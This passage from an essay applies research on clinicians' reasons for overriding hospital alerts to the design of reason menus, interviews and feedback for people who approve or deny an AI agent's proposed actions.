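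They would also remove "No Overridden Reason Selected" from the menu, which could easily backfire. If everyone who chose it had clicked "Physician Approved Override" instead, that code would have risen from 43% of overrides to 81%. Every override would then have appeared to have a reason, and the hospitals would have lost their only reliable measure of how often doctors had none to give.

An honest "no specific reason" option is therefore worth keeping, and it need not stop people from explaining themselves. Clinicians in the Chicago pilots could leave the box blank, and the chart would then state that they had given no justification. They still wrote something about 64% of the time, ranging from 21% for unnecessary tests to 76% for opioids. Some may have done so only to keep that statement out of the chart, which could help explain the stock phrases.

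For a denial, the option could read "Something seems wrong, but I can't say what". A reviewer with a vague doubt could then stop the action without inventing an explanation, and the developer would know to look at the prompt. For approvals, it is safer to check a random sample of them all, whatever the recorded reason, than to send every "no specific reason" above the risk level to a second reviewer. Reviewers would soon learn to avoid an option that always led to a second review, and the company would again collect invented reasons.

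Interviews about a sample of decisions can recover reasons that reviewers never recorded. Al Wahsh and colleagues used interviews to trace a rise in overrides to a change in the rules on masks. Khan and Schnipper's interviews took between ten and 30 minutes each. Ten 15-minute interviews a month would take two and a half hours of reviewers' time. The company should choose the decisions at random instead of asking for volunteers, and hold each interview within a day or so, while the reviewer still remembers what was on the screen. The interviewer should not be the reviewer's manager. "What did you look at before you decided?" is a better opening question than "Why did you approve this?", which invites the reviewer to defend the decision. Reviewers may still give a tidy explanation that they thought of afterwards.

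The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers what their reasons changed. A message might read: "Fourteen of you wrote that roles had no end date. The agent now has to propose one." The 2018 study similarly suggests that staff might use "Inaccurate warning" more if they knew someone was monitoring it. Good evidence shows that comments help hospitals find broken alerts, but none of these studies measured whether people write better reasons once they hear about the results. Reviewers who learn that complaints can get rid of a prompt may also start to complain about prompts that are merely inconvenient.

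A company could test this remedy fairly easily by sending the message to a random half of its reviewers for three months, then having someone who doesn't know who received it judge whether each written reason adds anything to the decision. Detecting a rise in the share of informative reasons from 50% to 60% takes about 390 reasons from each group, which a company that collects 80 a day would have in ten working days. The test also needs a few dozen reviewers, because one person's reasons tend to resemble each other, and with only a few reviewers the results would mostly reflect their individual writing habits.
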